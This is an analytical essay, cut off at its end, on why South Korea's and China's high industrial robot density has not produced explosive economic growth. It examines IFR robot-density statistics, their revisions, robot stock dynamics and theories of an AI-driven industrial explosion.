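# Why high robot density in South Korea and China has not produced explosive growth

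## The expectation that robots could set off explosive growth, and the two countries that seem to test it

An industrial robot is a machine, most often a jointed arm that moves along several axes, which factories use to weld, paint, lift parts or load other machines. Its owner can reprogram it when the product changes, unlike a bottling line built for a single job. According to counts by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, and China installs more than half of the world's new ones.

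Several economists and AI researchers have argued in recent years that robots directed by capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) could one day push economic growth to roughly ten times its present pace. They reason that if machines could do all the work of making more machines, the supply of workers would no longer limit how many could be made. South Korea and China seem to offer a test of this argument, because they have gone further with factory robots than any other country, yet their economies grow at ordinary rates. How much this counts against the argument depends on what conditions explosive growth would require.

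### Growth regimes, explosive growth and doubling times

A growth regime is a long period in which the growth rate stays roughly stable. The industrial countries have been in one for about two centuries. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, describe it with two regularities that go back to a 1957 paper by the economist Nicholas Kaldor: averaged over long periods, output per person grows at a near-constant rate, and wages make up a near-constant share of output. According to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, income per person in the leading economies has grown about 2% a year since 1900.

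Growth has not been steady over a longer span. In the blog post accompanying his *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson cites estimates that, ten thousand years ago, world output took around 3,000 years to double. It now takes 20 to 30 years. He notes that estimates for such early periods are very uncertain, but growth was clearly far slower then. Trammell and Korinek conclude that near-constant growth is specific to particular countries in a particular period, and that AI could conceivably change the growth regime as much as the Industrial Revolution did if it passes certain thresholds.

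Davidson's threshold for explosive growth is 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is about ten times as fast as the average since 1900, which is about 3% a year. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a stricter definition, which requires real world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes quick rebounds from deep slumps and increases due only to rising prices.

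The definition of explosive growth concerns the whole world, so South Korea and China could at most show a local version of it. A country with a fifth of world output that grew by 30% in a year would contribute only six percentage points to world growth. A country can also grow very fast for a while by adopting techniques that richer countries already use, but this catch-up growth, as economists call it, is not possible for the world as a whole.

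A quantity growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 23 years at 3% growth and about 2.6 years at 30%. Davidson illustrates the difference with electrification. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring electricity into their factories and homes; with growth ten times as fast, the same change would have taken seven years.

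### The industrial explosion hypothesis

Davidson uses laptops to explain why adding machines does not already produce this kind of growth. If the workers who would gain most from them received a billion of the best laptops, output would rise. A second billion would help less, and after ten billion, another billion would make hardly any difference, because a laptop needs a person to use it and there are only so many people. If someone could also build AI systems that do whatever a person can do with a laptop, there would be no shortage of users, and adding laptops and AI systems together could keep raising output.

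Trammell and Korinek express the same contrast in a standard formula for output, Y:

Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is the number of workers, and A and B measure how productive each is. ρ measures how easily capital can replace labour. When ρ is below zero, as estimates for existing economies suggest, production needs both. Take ρ = −1 and let AK and BL both equal 100. Output is then 50. Ten times as much capital raises it to about 91, but no amount of capital can raise it past 100, the limit set by the workforce. When ρ is above zero, capital can replace labour, and output approaches AK as capital accumulates. Ignoring wear and tear, growth then settles at the rate sA whatever the number of workers, where s is the share of output that people save and invest and A is the output from each unit of capital.

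The industrial explosion is the physical version of this second case. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation labels a rough note, describes a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Once machines directed by AI can do all physical labour, they can do every economic task, including making more machines. In Forethought's account, a whole array of factories reproduces together, with some machines making parts for the machines that make parts for others, so no single robot needs to copy itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also include mines, power plants and chip factories. They expect such an industrial base to double many times, with each doubling taking perhaps a few years or a few months, because human labour would no longer limit its growth.

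These predictions of explosive growth all depend on a demanding condition. Forethought's requires the full automation of physical labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse's requires AI and dextrous robots that can replace almost all skilled human labour. Davidson's, which concerns growth in general, requires AI that can replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. Even if the condition were met, nobody cited here is certain that explosive growth would follow. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and Davidson gave AI-driven explosive growth at least a 10% chance.

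Forethought also expects AI to automate thinking work before physical work, so the first industrial gains would come from human workers following an AI's instructions. It guesses, very roughly, that this alone would cause a one-time tenfold rise in physical output. Robots would replace the workers only afterwards. If that order is right, the first surge in production could come without any rise in the number of robots per worker.

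None of these writers claims that the robots now in factories can start the loop. Forethought describes physical labour today as a mixture of people and specialised robots, with people directing the whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that machines took over much factory work long ago, yet the stock of machines did not grow explosively. They attribute this to human labour, which has always complemented machines and so eventually limits what more machines can add. They compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in unfamiliar settings to that of "an extremely drunk person". Their account of the past fits South Korea and China well, but it was written when the slow growth of heavily automated economies was already known, so the fit is weaker support than a successful forecast would be.

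### The growth record of South Korea and China

Both countries grew fastest before they had many robots. South Korea's output rose by about 9% a year from the 1960s to the 1980s, and China's by about 10% a year in the 1990s and 2000s, while both moved farm workers into factories and adopted foreign technology. Few large economies have kept up such rates for so long, but these rates are only about a third of the threshold for explosive growth.

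South Korea's growth has since slowed. The Bank of Korea, its central bank, estimates that the country's potential growth, the rate it can sustain without fuelling inflation, fell from 4.1% a year in 2006–2010 to 3.4%, then 2.6%, then 2.3% in 2021–2025. These estimates come from *Bank of Korea forecasts potential economic growth at 2.4%*, a summary of Korea Herald reporting by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News. Actual growth averaged 2.5% a year in 2021–2025 (*BOK estimates S. Korea's potential growth rate at 2.4% for 2026-2028*, The Korea Times, 2026). In 2025 it was 1.0%, according to central bank figures in Korean Re's bulletin *Korean Economy*.

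South Korea's growth then picked up, with output rising by 3.6% over the first three quarters of 2026, according to Qazinform's *South Korea's GDP grows 1% in Q3 on strong exports and investment* (2026). The Bank of Korea forecasts growth of 3.9% for the whole year and 4.1% for 2027. The bank has also raised its estimate of potential growth to 2.4%, the first increase in a series that uses data from 2000 onwards. The obvious cause of the faster growth is foreign demand for chips to equip AI data centres, rather than robots. Lee Dong-won, a director general at the bank, attributed about half of the third quarter's year-on-year growth to semiconductors alone, in The Korea Times' *Chip exports drive Korea's Q3 growth to 1%, triple BOK forecast* (2026). The bank considers it too early to say whether the faster pace will last beyond 2028.

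South Korea's nominal GDP, which values output at current prices, rose by 26.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, the largest increase in about 47 years (Money Today, 2026). That is close to 30%, but it is misleading as a measure of growth in output because most of the increase came from higher prices. Real GDP rose by 3.7%.

China's economy grew by 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to official statistics in Financial Express' *China's economy grew 4.5% in Q3* (2026). China's factories made 29.1% more industrial robots than a year earlier, according to the same release. That is almost exactly the growth rate that would count as explosive for the world economy, and more than six times the rate at which China's economy grew. Fast growth in a single product is not rare, and output of lithium-ion batteries rose by 39.5% over the same months.

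The last column of the table gives the doubling time that each rate would imply if it lasted.

| Economy and period | Real growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| World, average since 1900 | about 3% | 23 |
| South Korea, 1960s to 1980s | about 9% | 8 |
| China, 1990s and 2000s | about 10% | 7 |
| South Korea, 2021–2025 | 2.5% | 28 |
| South Korea, 2025 | 1.0% | 70 |
| South Korea, first three quarters of 2026 | 3.6% | 20 |
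| China, first three quarters of 2026 | 4.6% | 15 |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that GDP could understate an industrial explosion, by which they mean physical expansion in goods, buildings and infrastructure. When one sector becomes very productive, its prices can fall so far that it shrinks as a share of the economy, as American farming did over the twentieth century. But there is no sign of a hidden boom in the Chinese data. Output at the larger industrial firms rose by 5.3% in the same nine months, only a little faster than GDP.

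### The inference, and three ways to read the two cases

The argument that South Korea and China disprove the expectation runs as follows.

1. If robots can set off explosive growth, growth should be exceptionally fast, or at least accelerating, where robots are most plentiful.
2. Robots are most plentiful in South Korea, relative to factory workers, and in China, by yearly installations.
3. Growth in these two countries is not exceptionally fast, and robots are not making it accelerate.
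4. Therefore robots cannot set off explosive growth.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. The third looks sound on the figures above, provided the chip boom is driving South Korea's recent upturn. The second is broadly true, although robots per worker and robots installed per year are different measures. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, which is about robots being plentiful, whereas Forethought and the others write about machines that can do nearly all the work. Optimists rely on the same premise when they take a rising robot count as a sign that explosive growth has begun.

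A critic can defend that premise and argue that the two cases do refute the hypothesis. Forethought expects physical labour to be automated gradually, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fairly gradual start before growth accelerates. If each step of automation brings some acceleration, the countries furthest along should be showing a little of it by now. Instead, South Korea's potential growth fell by more than two fifths while the country built up its robots. But other factors, including an ageing population and low birth rates, were pulling growth down at the same time and could have hidden a modest gain from robots. The critic also needs some reason to think that partial automation would produce a gain large enough to see.

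Others will reply that South Korea and China don't test the hypothesis, because it is about what happens once machines can do all physical work, and people in both countries still do a great deal of it. The logic is hard to fault, but it protects the hypothesis from any evidence that could arrive before automation is nearly complete. People who make this argument should say what they would expect to see earlier and what would change their minds.

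The two cases may refute the use of robot density as a sign of explosive growth while leaving open whether robots could cause it. Density measures how automated an economy is, which is different from how fast its automated part can expand itself. A country can fill its factories with robots that all still depend on human work for parts, installation and upkeep. If the most robot-dense country in the world can slow down for fifteen years, a high level of automation is a poor sign that explosive growth is under way. However, density might start to matter only above some level that no country has reached, and two cases cannot rule that out.

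Growth rates alone cannot show which of these readings is right. Choosing between them requires establishing first what the figure for robots per worker counts, and then what robots have added to output and how much human work goes into making and installing each new one.

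## What robot density counts, and what can move it

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in operation for every 10,000 people employed in manufacturing:

D = 10,000 × R ÷ E

R is the operational stock, the estimated number of robots in use, and E is the number of manufacturing workers. In April 2026 the IFR put South Korea's density in 2024 at 1,220, or about one robot for every eight workers. The world average was 132, or one robot for every 76 workers. Both R and E are less reliable than these figures make them appear, and changes in E alone have moved countries far up or down the rankings.

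### Which machines count as robots

*World Robotics 2025*, the federation's yearbook (Müller, 2025), counts a machine as an industrial robot only if it is an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes, which are the directions in which it can slide or turn. The machine must also be multipurpose, meaning that it can be adapted to a different application by altering its mechanical parts.

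These rules leave out most automation. Conveyors, lifts and knitting machines do not count, because each does only one kind of job. Machines that put components on circuit boards and devices that only load and unload a machine tool do not count either. Self-driving carts that carry parts around a factory are service robots, which have separate statistics. If a cart has a robot arm on top, only the arm counts as an industrial robot. A textile mill or an oil refinery can therefore run with very few people and still have hardly any robots by this definition.

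Among the borderline cases, IFR counts the robots that move silicon wafers around a chip plant, because they have their own control systems. It also counts robots that handle flat panels for screens. South Korea makes a great many chips and screens, so counting these robots probably raises its robot density.

*Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022) points out that every robot counts as one unit, whatever its size or quality. A robot's speed, price, task and working hours don't affect the total either, so an arm that welds through three shifts adds as much to R as one that stands idle most of the week. The paper also reports IFR's assumption that the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of an installed system. The rest goes on computers, software and surrounding equipment, which are not counted.

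### How IFR estimates the number in use

IFR estimates the number of robots in use from suppliers' reports of how many they install or ship each year. It adds up the last twelve years of these figures, assuming that every robot works for twelve years and is then retired immediately. Japan is the exception, because the Japanese Robot Association reports that country's stock itself.

Müller acknowledges that this assumption is weak. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that robots last closer to 15 years, while some cheap models sold recently may last less than five. For a country that installs the same number every year, a service life of 15 years instead of 12 would raise the estimated stock by 25%. For a country whose installations grow by 15% a year, the same change would add only about 8%, because most of its robots are new. The assumption therefore matters when comparing long-established users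 of robots with newer ones, but its effect is far too small to explain South Korea's lead.

### The workers in the denominator

Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1,000 employees* (2026) lists many sources for the employment figures, including the OECD, the International Labour Organization, Eurostat, the China Statistical Yearbook, South Korea's Ministry of Employment and Labour and Singapore's Ministry of Manpower. These sources may differ in whom they count. For example, household surveys can include self-employed people, whom employer surveys miss. Müller adds that employment data arrive late, so IFR often has to use preliminary or estimated figures and revise them later.

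The table shows the densities in three successive announcements: IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024), the April 2026 release, and IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), published in November.

| | 2023 (published November 2024) | 2024 (published April 2026) | 2025 (published November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
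| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| Japan | 419 | 446 | 452 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |

In 2024, IFR described a world average robot density of 162 as a record. Two years later, it described 152 as a new peak. The average fell mainly because IFR changed its count of Chinese workers. Meanwhile, the number of robots grew from 3.9 million in 2022, according to Wiley Industry News' *Robot density rises to new record*, to 5 million in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

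### The revision of the Chinese figure

For several years China seemed to climb the robot density rankings very quickly. ITIF's *China Surpassed the United States in Industrial Robot Density in 2021* (2023), a short commentary by a Washington policy institute, took its claim from an IFR release. By the IFR's November 2024 announcement, China had reached third place, ahead of Germany and Japan. I-Connect007's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* quoted Takayuki Ito, then the IFR's president, as saying that China had managed this despite a "huge manufacturing workforce of around 37 million people".

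That number is far too low. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, turned the formula round to find the workforce behind each published density:

E = 10,000 × R ÷ D

For the United States, this gives 12.9 million workers in 2023, which matches the official survey of employers. For China, 1.76 million robots at a density of 470 give about 37 million workers. The closest figure in the Chinese yearbook is 35.8 million for "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that omits private companies and rural ones. China's 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees across all types of employer, plus 18 million self-employed people. ameliakmichael used the 105 million figure to calculate a density of 167.

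In April 2026 IFR switched to updated labour data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. On that data, China's density for 2024 was 166 robots per 10,000 workers, 22nd in the world. Since China had about 2 million robots, this density implies a workforce of about 120 million.

The close match between the two results, 167 and 166, is partly luck. The blogger's figure is for 2023 and leaves out the self-employed. IFR reported that its own figure was 17% higher than a year earlier, which puts the revised density for 2023 at about 142. With 1.76 million robots, that implies 124 million workers, close to the census total with the self-employed included. So IFR now seems to count the self-employed in China. Its American figure matches a survey that leaves them out, which suggests that the denominators still differ from country to country. With employees only, China's density for 2024 would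 be about 190, still too low to regain third place.

| China | Robots | Density | Implied workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as first published | 1.76 million | 470 | 37 million |
| 2023, after the revision | 1.76 million | about 142 | 124 million |
| 2024 | about 2 million | 166 | about 120 million |

The first two rows describe the same robots in the same factories. China dropped nineteen places in the ranking while its stock of robots grew. On the new count, China also had not overtaken the United States, since its revised density for 2023 is only about half the American one.

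China has the largest stock of robots in the world, and Ameliakmichael found no reason to doubt the figures for it. China's robot density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, or about 20% a year, according to IFR's *Roboterdichte*, the German version of the November 2026 announcement. But at 193 robots per 10,000 workers, it is still only about a quarter above the world average. This makes China a weak test of whether having many robots per factory worker produces explosive growth, but a much better test of whether a large stock or fast installation does.

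### Splitting South Korea's growth into robots and workers

Density can rise because a country has more robots or because it has fewer factory workers. If r is the growth rate of the stock and e the growth rate of employment, the growth rate of density, d, follows from

1 + d = (1 + r) ÷ (1 + e)

For small rates, the growth rate of robot density is roughly the growth rate of robots minus the growth rate of factory employment. If a country keeps the same number of robots and loses a tenth of its factory workers, its density rises by 11%. If robots and workers both increase by 5%, density does not change. When firms replace workers with robots, density rises both because there are more robots and because there are fewer workers.

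South Korea's density grew by an average of 7% a year between 2019 and 2024, according to the April 2026 release, which implies a starting point of about 870. Growth was uneven. IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* gives 1,000 for 2021, and the figure was 1,012 in both 2022 and 2023. It then rose to 1,220 in 2024, which accounts for more than half of the five-year increase, and fell to 1,066 a year later.

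New robots cannot explain the 21% jump in density. With a constant workforce, the number of robots would have to rise by 21% too. South Korea installed 30,600 robots in 2024, after about 31,000 a year since 2019, according to The Robot Report. For 30,600 robots to increase the stock by 21%, the stock could have been no more than about 150,000 at the end of 2023. But South Korea installed about 155,000 from 2019 to 2023 alone, and IFR's method also counts robots installed in the seven years before that.

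The true stock must be much larger. Twelve years of installations at the recent pace would give roughly 370,000 robots, so one year's new robots would add about 8%, before subtracting any that reached the end of their twelve years. If the stock stayed at about 370,000, the published densities would imply that South Korea had 3.7 million factory workers in 2023, 3.0 million in 2024 and 3.5 million in 2025. An economy growing at an ordinary pace does not lose a sixth of its factory workforce in one year and regain most of it the next. The most likely explanation is that the IFR used preliminary or differently defined employment data for 2024, as Müller warns can happen. This is an inference, because the federation's announcements explain neither the jump in density nor the fall.

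The trend therefore depends heavily on the end year. Density grew by 7% a year from 2019 to 2024, but by only 3.4% a year from 2019 to 2025. If the robot stock grew by 4% a year throughout, the first rate would mean that factory employment shrank by nearly 3% a year, and the second that it grew slightly. The lower rate is probably closer to the truth because it does not end on the odd figure for 2024, though the employment data for 2019 and 2025 may not be fully comparable either. South Korea still leads by a wide margin on any of these figures.

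### Industry mix and the size of a country

A country's robot density is the average of its industries' densities, weighted by how many people work in each. Car makers and electronics firms buy the most industrial robots, so a country with many workers in those industries will have a high density even if its factories are no more automated than similar factories elsewhere.

Suppose that car and electronics plants everywhere have 2,000 robots per 10,000 workers, and all other plants have 200. A country with 40% of its factory workers in cars and electronics would have a density of 0.4 × 2,000 + 0.6 × 200 = 920. With 15% of workers in those industries, the density would be 470. The first country looks almost twice as automated, although plants of the same kind are equally automated in both. IFR explains South Korea's high figure by its electronics and car industries. Measuring how much of the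 country's lead remains after allowing for this would require comparing densities industry by industry.

Singapore shows a related effect. The IFR explains its second place by noting, correctly, that a small country with few manufacturing workers can reach a high density with a relatively small stock of robots. Smallness alone does not raise the ratio, but it allows specialisation. A city-state's factories can belong mostly to a few robot-heavy industries, while a large country's average also includes food plants, sawmills and clothing workshops. With a manufacturing workforce of about 120 million, China would need more than 10 million robots to match Singapore's density, twice the world's current stock. It would be fairer to compare Singapore with a single industrial region of China.

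IFR must also have revised Singapore's earlier figures heavily. It reports that Singapore's density grew by 13% a year from 2019 to reach 818 in 2024, which implies about 440 in 2019. But IFR's *Robot Race*, a ranking from around the start of the decade, put Singapore first, ahead of South Korea, and at 440 it would have been far behind.

### What the ratio can and cannot tell about growth

Density is useful for comparing how widely firms in different countries have adopted one kind of machine. It works best within a single industry, or between countries with a similar mix of industries and similar employment statistics. The gap between Germany's density of 469 and the United States' 323 probably reflects, at least partly, a real difference in adoption. Japan's density is 452, and its gap with Germany is too small to mean much.

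Robot density is a limited measure of automation because it does not measure the share of work that machines do. South Korea now has about nine factory workers for each robot, but those robots might do a twentieth of its factory work or a third, depending on how fast they run and which tasks they do. Robot density also leaves out everyone who works outside manufacturing, which is most workers in a modern economy.

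Density also gives no information about the self-expansion rate, which is the yearly rate at which a set of machines can enlarge itself from its own output, without added human labour. Two countries could each have 1,000 robots per 10,000 factory workers and have very different self-expansion rates. If one imports all its robots from plants abroad where people do much of the work, its robots cannot multiply without outside labour. If the other builds its robots in automated factories, using parts from other automated factories and metal from automated mines, its robots might multiply quickly. Their densities are still identical, because R is the same wherever the robots were made and E does not depend on how much human work went into making them.

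The growth rate of density does not solve the problem, because it mixes changes in employment with changes in the robot stock, and a country can increase its stock by buying more robots. In *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026), Samantha Mou, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, notes that the robot market tends to grow more slowly in countries where density is already high. One might expect the opposite if installed robots were already doing much to help produce more robots nearby. But the pattern is weak evidence against such an effect, because robots in one country may be making machines for another.

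An industrial explosion might raise robot density a great deal, if unstaffed factories multiplied while existing ones kept their workers. But a country could reach the same density without an explosion. If its stock of robots stayed fixed while its factories gradually lost their workers, its density would rise without limit.

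## How a country's robot stock grows, and why it levels off

A country's stock of robots grows when its factories install more new robots in a year than they retire. If S is the stock at the end of one year, I the number of robots that factories install during the next year, and R the number they retire in it, then

stock at the end of the next year = S + I − R

Suppose a country installs ten robots every year and each lasts 12 years. The stock rises by ten a year until it reaches 120. In the thirteenth year the first ten wear out, so the ten new ones only replace them, and the stock stays at 120. If yearly installations are constant, the stock levels off at yearly installations times service life. For the stock to keep growing, installations must keep growing too. Once installations have grown by 5% a year for longer than a robot lasts, the stock also grows by 5% a year.

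IFR assumes that robots outside Japan last exactly 12 years, so past installations determine future retirements in its statistics. IFR's *Worldwide distribution of industrial robots* (2019) lists installations for 2013 to 2018, which are the retirements for 2025 to 2030. The world began 2025 with 4.66 million robots. Factories installed about 601,000 that year, and 178,000 reached the end of their 12 years. That gives 5.09 million, a rise of 9%, which matches the increase that IFR reported.

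### South Korea's plateau

South Korea has installed about 31,000 robots a year since 2019. At that pace, its stock would level off at about 372,000, one of the largest in the world, and could stay at that size indefinitely.

South Korea is already most of the way to this plateau. According to the IFR, it had about 300,000 robots in 2018, twice as many as five years before, so the stock had been growing by about 15% a year. By Müller's figures, it had about 392,000 at the end of 2024, or 8.4% of the world's robots, so growth since 2018 had averaged less than 5% a year.

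The stock is now above the plateau because factories bought more robots in the 2010s than they do today. Installations rose to 38,285 in 2015, peaked at 41,373 in 2016 and stayed close to 40,000 for the next two years. The robots from those four years reach the end of their assumed lives between 2027 and 2030. If South Korea keeps installing 31,000 a year, its stock will peak at about 407,000 at the end of 2026 and fall to about 374,000 by 2030.

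Purchases may pick up before then. IFR expects new investments by car makers to take effect in 2027 and 2028, and thinks demand may grow in 2027. But factories would have to install about 39,000 robots a year from 2027 to 2030, a quarter more than now, to keep the stock from shrinking.

Assuming a longer service life raises the plateau and delays the peak. If robots last 15 years, the plateau is 465,000 robots and the peak comes about three years later. The stock still stops growing if annual installations stop growing.

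### China's fast growth and where it leads

China's factories installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 20% more than in 2024 and 59% of the world total. By Müller's count, they started the year with 2,027,190 robots. Dividing installations by this starting stock gives a gross growth rate of 17.5%. Subtracting the robots due for retirement first gives a net rate of 15.7%. Only 36,560 were due, because China bought few robots in 2013. South Korea's gross rate that year was 7.7% and its net rate was about 2%.

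China's robot stock is growing partly because most of its robots are fairly new. Installations rose by about 60% in 2021, to more than 268,000, and then stayed near 290,000 until 2024, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. Installations hardly rose over the last two of those years, but the stock grew by about a third because almost none of the robots were old enough to be retired. Even if installations stayed at 354,000 from now on, the stock would grow by another 80%, to about 4.2 million in 2036, before levelling off.

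IFR (2026) calls the Chinese market "far from saturated" and forecasts that annual installations will grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029. The table shows the robot stock that would result, with the lower figure in each range for 5% growth and the higher for 10%.

| Year | Installed | Retired | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 354,000 | 37,000 | 2.34 million | 15.7% |
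| 2026 | 372,000–389,000 | 57,000 | 2.66–2.68 million | 13–14% |
| 2027 | 390,000–428,000 | 69,000 | 2.98–3.04 million | 12–13% |
| 2028 | 410,000–471,000 | 97,000 | 3.29–3.41 million | 11–12% |
| 2029 | 430,000–518,000 | 156,000 | 3.57–3.77 million | 8–11% |

China would set a new record for installations every year, but the growth rate of its stock would fall by a third or more. If installations then stopped growing, the stock would level off around 2040 at 5.2 to 6.2 million robots. So a country's stock can grow very fast and still level off later, as South Korea's did after 2013.

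These forecasts deserve some caution. Müller explains that IFR bases them on economic factors, technological progress and the opinions of robot makers, large users and national associations. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) forecast growth of around 10% a year in China until 2028. Installations rose by 20% in the first year, but IFR still lowered its forecast. IFR also expected 575,000 installations worldwide in 2025, about 26,000 fewer than the actual number.

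At 9% a year, the world's robot stock would double in about eight years. IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, but retirements will more than double, from 178,000 in 2025 to 400,000 in 2029. If installations grow steadily between the two forecasts, the stock's growth slows to about 6% a year by 2029, and at that rate it would take more than eleven years to double.

Nearly all of the increase in world robot installations in 2025 also took place in China. Factories outside China installed about 247,000 robots in both 2024 and 2025, as gains in the United States, India, Brazil and elsewhere roughly offset declines in Japan, Germany and other countries.

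### S-shaped adoption and compounding growth

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the yearly increase in the stock is

r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here r is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling, the number of robots firms would find worth using at current prices and with robots' current abilities. Compounding growth has no ceiling, and the yearly increase is r × S. When S is very small compared with K, the term in brackets is almost 1, so the two formulas give nearly the same result.

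The table follows both curves from a stock of 1% of the ceiling, with r at 25% a year, compounded continuously.

| Years | Compounding stock, % of K | S-shaped stock, % of K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 20 | 17 |
| 16 | 55 | 36 |
| 20 | 148 | 60 |
| 24 | 403 | 80 |

After eight years, when the stock has grown about sevenfold, the curves differ by only 6%. No one could detect a difference that small in robot statistics, since assuming that robots last 15 years instead of 12 can change an estimated stock by 25%. The ceiling also couldn't be estimated from those first eight years, because a ceiling ten times as high would have produced almost the same numbers.

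In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield proposed a model that explains why adoption takes this shape. Firms hesitate over an unfamiliar machine, and each firm that uses it successfully makes the others less wary. Adoption therefore speeds up as users multiply, then slows as fewer firms are left to adopt. Mansfield applied the model to industrial robots in Japan and the United States in *Robots and the Imitation Process* (1990). He and other researchers had already used it for dozens of innovations, including diesel locomotives. *The diffusion of industrial robots in Japan and the United States* (1989), which drew on data from about 200 firms, also considered how robots spread within each firm. That spread affects the stock because a firm that buys one robot to try it out may end up with hundreds.

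Japan is the clearest example of a mature market. It installed 46,986 robots in 2000 and 45,566 in 2017, according to IFR. Installations reached about 55,000 in 2018 but dropped to 44,453 by 2024 and 36,219 in 2025. Müller warns that definitions changed between 2000 and 2001, so the 2000 figure is not strictly comparable with the later ones. Still, installations rose and fell for a quarter of a century without lasting growth, which is hard to reconcile with compounding. Japanese factories still buy tens of thousands of robots a year largely to replace the roughly 450,000 they already have.

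However, the ceiling, K, can rise as robots that cost less, have better vision or need less programming become worth using in more places. In 2024 China's food and drink makers installed 8,900 robots, 86% more than a year earlier, and its textile, leather and clothing firms installed 5,700, 29% more. Chinese suppliers sold four fifths of the robots in the first group and all of them in the second. The numbers were small, but these industries long had little use for robots. A plateau like South Korea's could therefore be followed by a second rise. Several S-curves in a row can look like steady compounding for decades, even if each one levels off.

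A shortage of skills can also hold a country below its ceiling. Müller reports that only a rather small share of companies use robots. Smaller firms in particular often lack the engineering knowledge to use them, and the specialists who fit robots into a production line are "quite often the bottleneck".

### What drives the purchases

Annual robot installations rise and fall mostly with the investment plans of a few industries. Car and electronics makers accounted for 82% of South Korea's demand for robots in 2018. When the electronics industry cut its installations by 18% in 2017, national installations fell by 4%, even though the country had more robots than ever. In 2018 both industries cut back, and national installations fell by another 5%.

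China's record year followed the same pattern. Its electronics makers installed about 13,000 more robots in 2025 than in 2024, its car makers about 22,000 more, and its metal and machinery firms about 24,000 more. These three groups account for the entire national increase of about 59,000. All other Chinese buyers together installed about 100,000 robots in both years, so the spread into food and clothing factories did not add to growth in 2025.

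A firm compares the cost of a robot with the cost of the work it replaces. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations worldwide at $16.7 billion, or about $31,000 for each of the 542,000 robots installed in 2024. If the robot makes up a third of the cost of a complete system, the system costs roughly $90,000. A $90,000 system that saves $30,000 a year in wages pays for itself in three years, or in nine years where wages are a third as high. Higher wages and cheaper robots both make more purchases worthwhile.

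The best evidence on cost comes from Japan. *Robots and employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) compares how fast prices fell for different kinds of robot between 1978 and 2017. Welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, and car makers, who do a lot of welding, then adopted robots faster than makers of electrical machinery, who do more assembly. National trends such as ageing cannot easily explain the difference, since both industries were in the same country. Across industries and local labour markets, falling robot prices increased both the number of robots and employment. The study tested the effect of robot prices, so it supports the role of wages only indirectly.

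Ageing may help to explain why South Korea and Japan have so many robots, but it is a poor explanation of how fast their stocks grow. IFR often names ageing as a cause of robot adoption. It expects more than a third of South Koreans to be over 65 by 2050, and says that this "helps to explain" why the country took up robots so readily. The mechanism is plausible, because fewer young workers should make factory labour scarcer and more expensive. But South Korea's population kept ageing after 2019 while its robot purchases stayed flat, and Japan's kept ageing through 25 years without lasting growth in installations.

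For China, IFR points to a labour shortage and, above all, to government policy. Jane Heffner, its president, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. In 2015, the government announced Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade manufacturing that included robots among its priorities. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is its successor in this field. According to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the new plan directs AI research towards physical uses and treats robots as a main driver of economic growth. Thousands of regional and sectoral plans must follow its aims.

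The timing only partly supports the claim that policy caused the boom. China's robot installations had already risen by 56% in 2014, the year before Made in China 2025 began. They rose by another 20% in 2015, 41% in 2016 and 62% in 2017, then fell by 1% in 2018. Policy may have prolonged a boom that would otherwise have faded, but showing this would require comparing similar firms with and without state support. Heffner's statement is weaker evidence than such a comparison because she speaks for an industry that gains from that support.

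Chinese policy aimed more visibly at building up domestic robot makers. Their share of the home market rose from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, then slipped to 55% in 2025 as foreign suppliers' sales grew faster. State support and lower prices are both likely reasons for the rise.

### Why this growth is not a self-expansion rate

In all these cases someone outside the robot industry decides to buy robots and pays for them. A car maker orders welding robots because it plans a new model, and pays with money from selling cars or from its lenders. The number of installations in a year is therefore

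I = spending on robots ÷ price per robot

If robots and the machines around them could expand by themselves, installations would instead depend on the stock:

I = b × S

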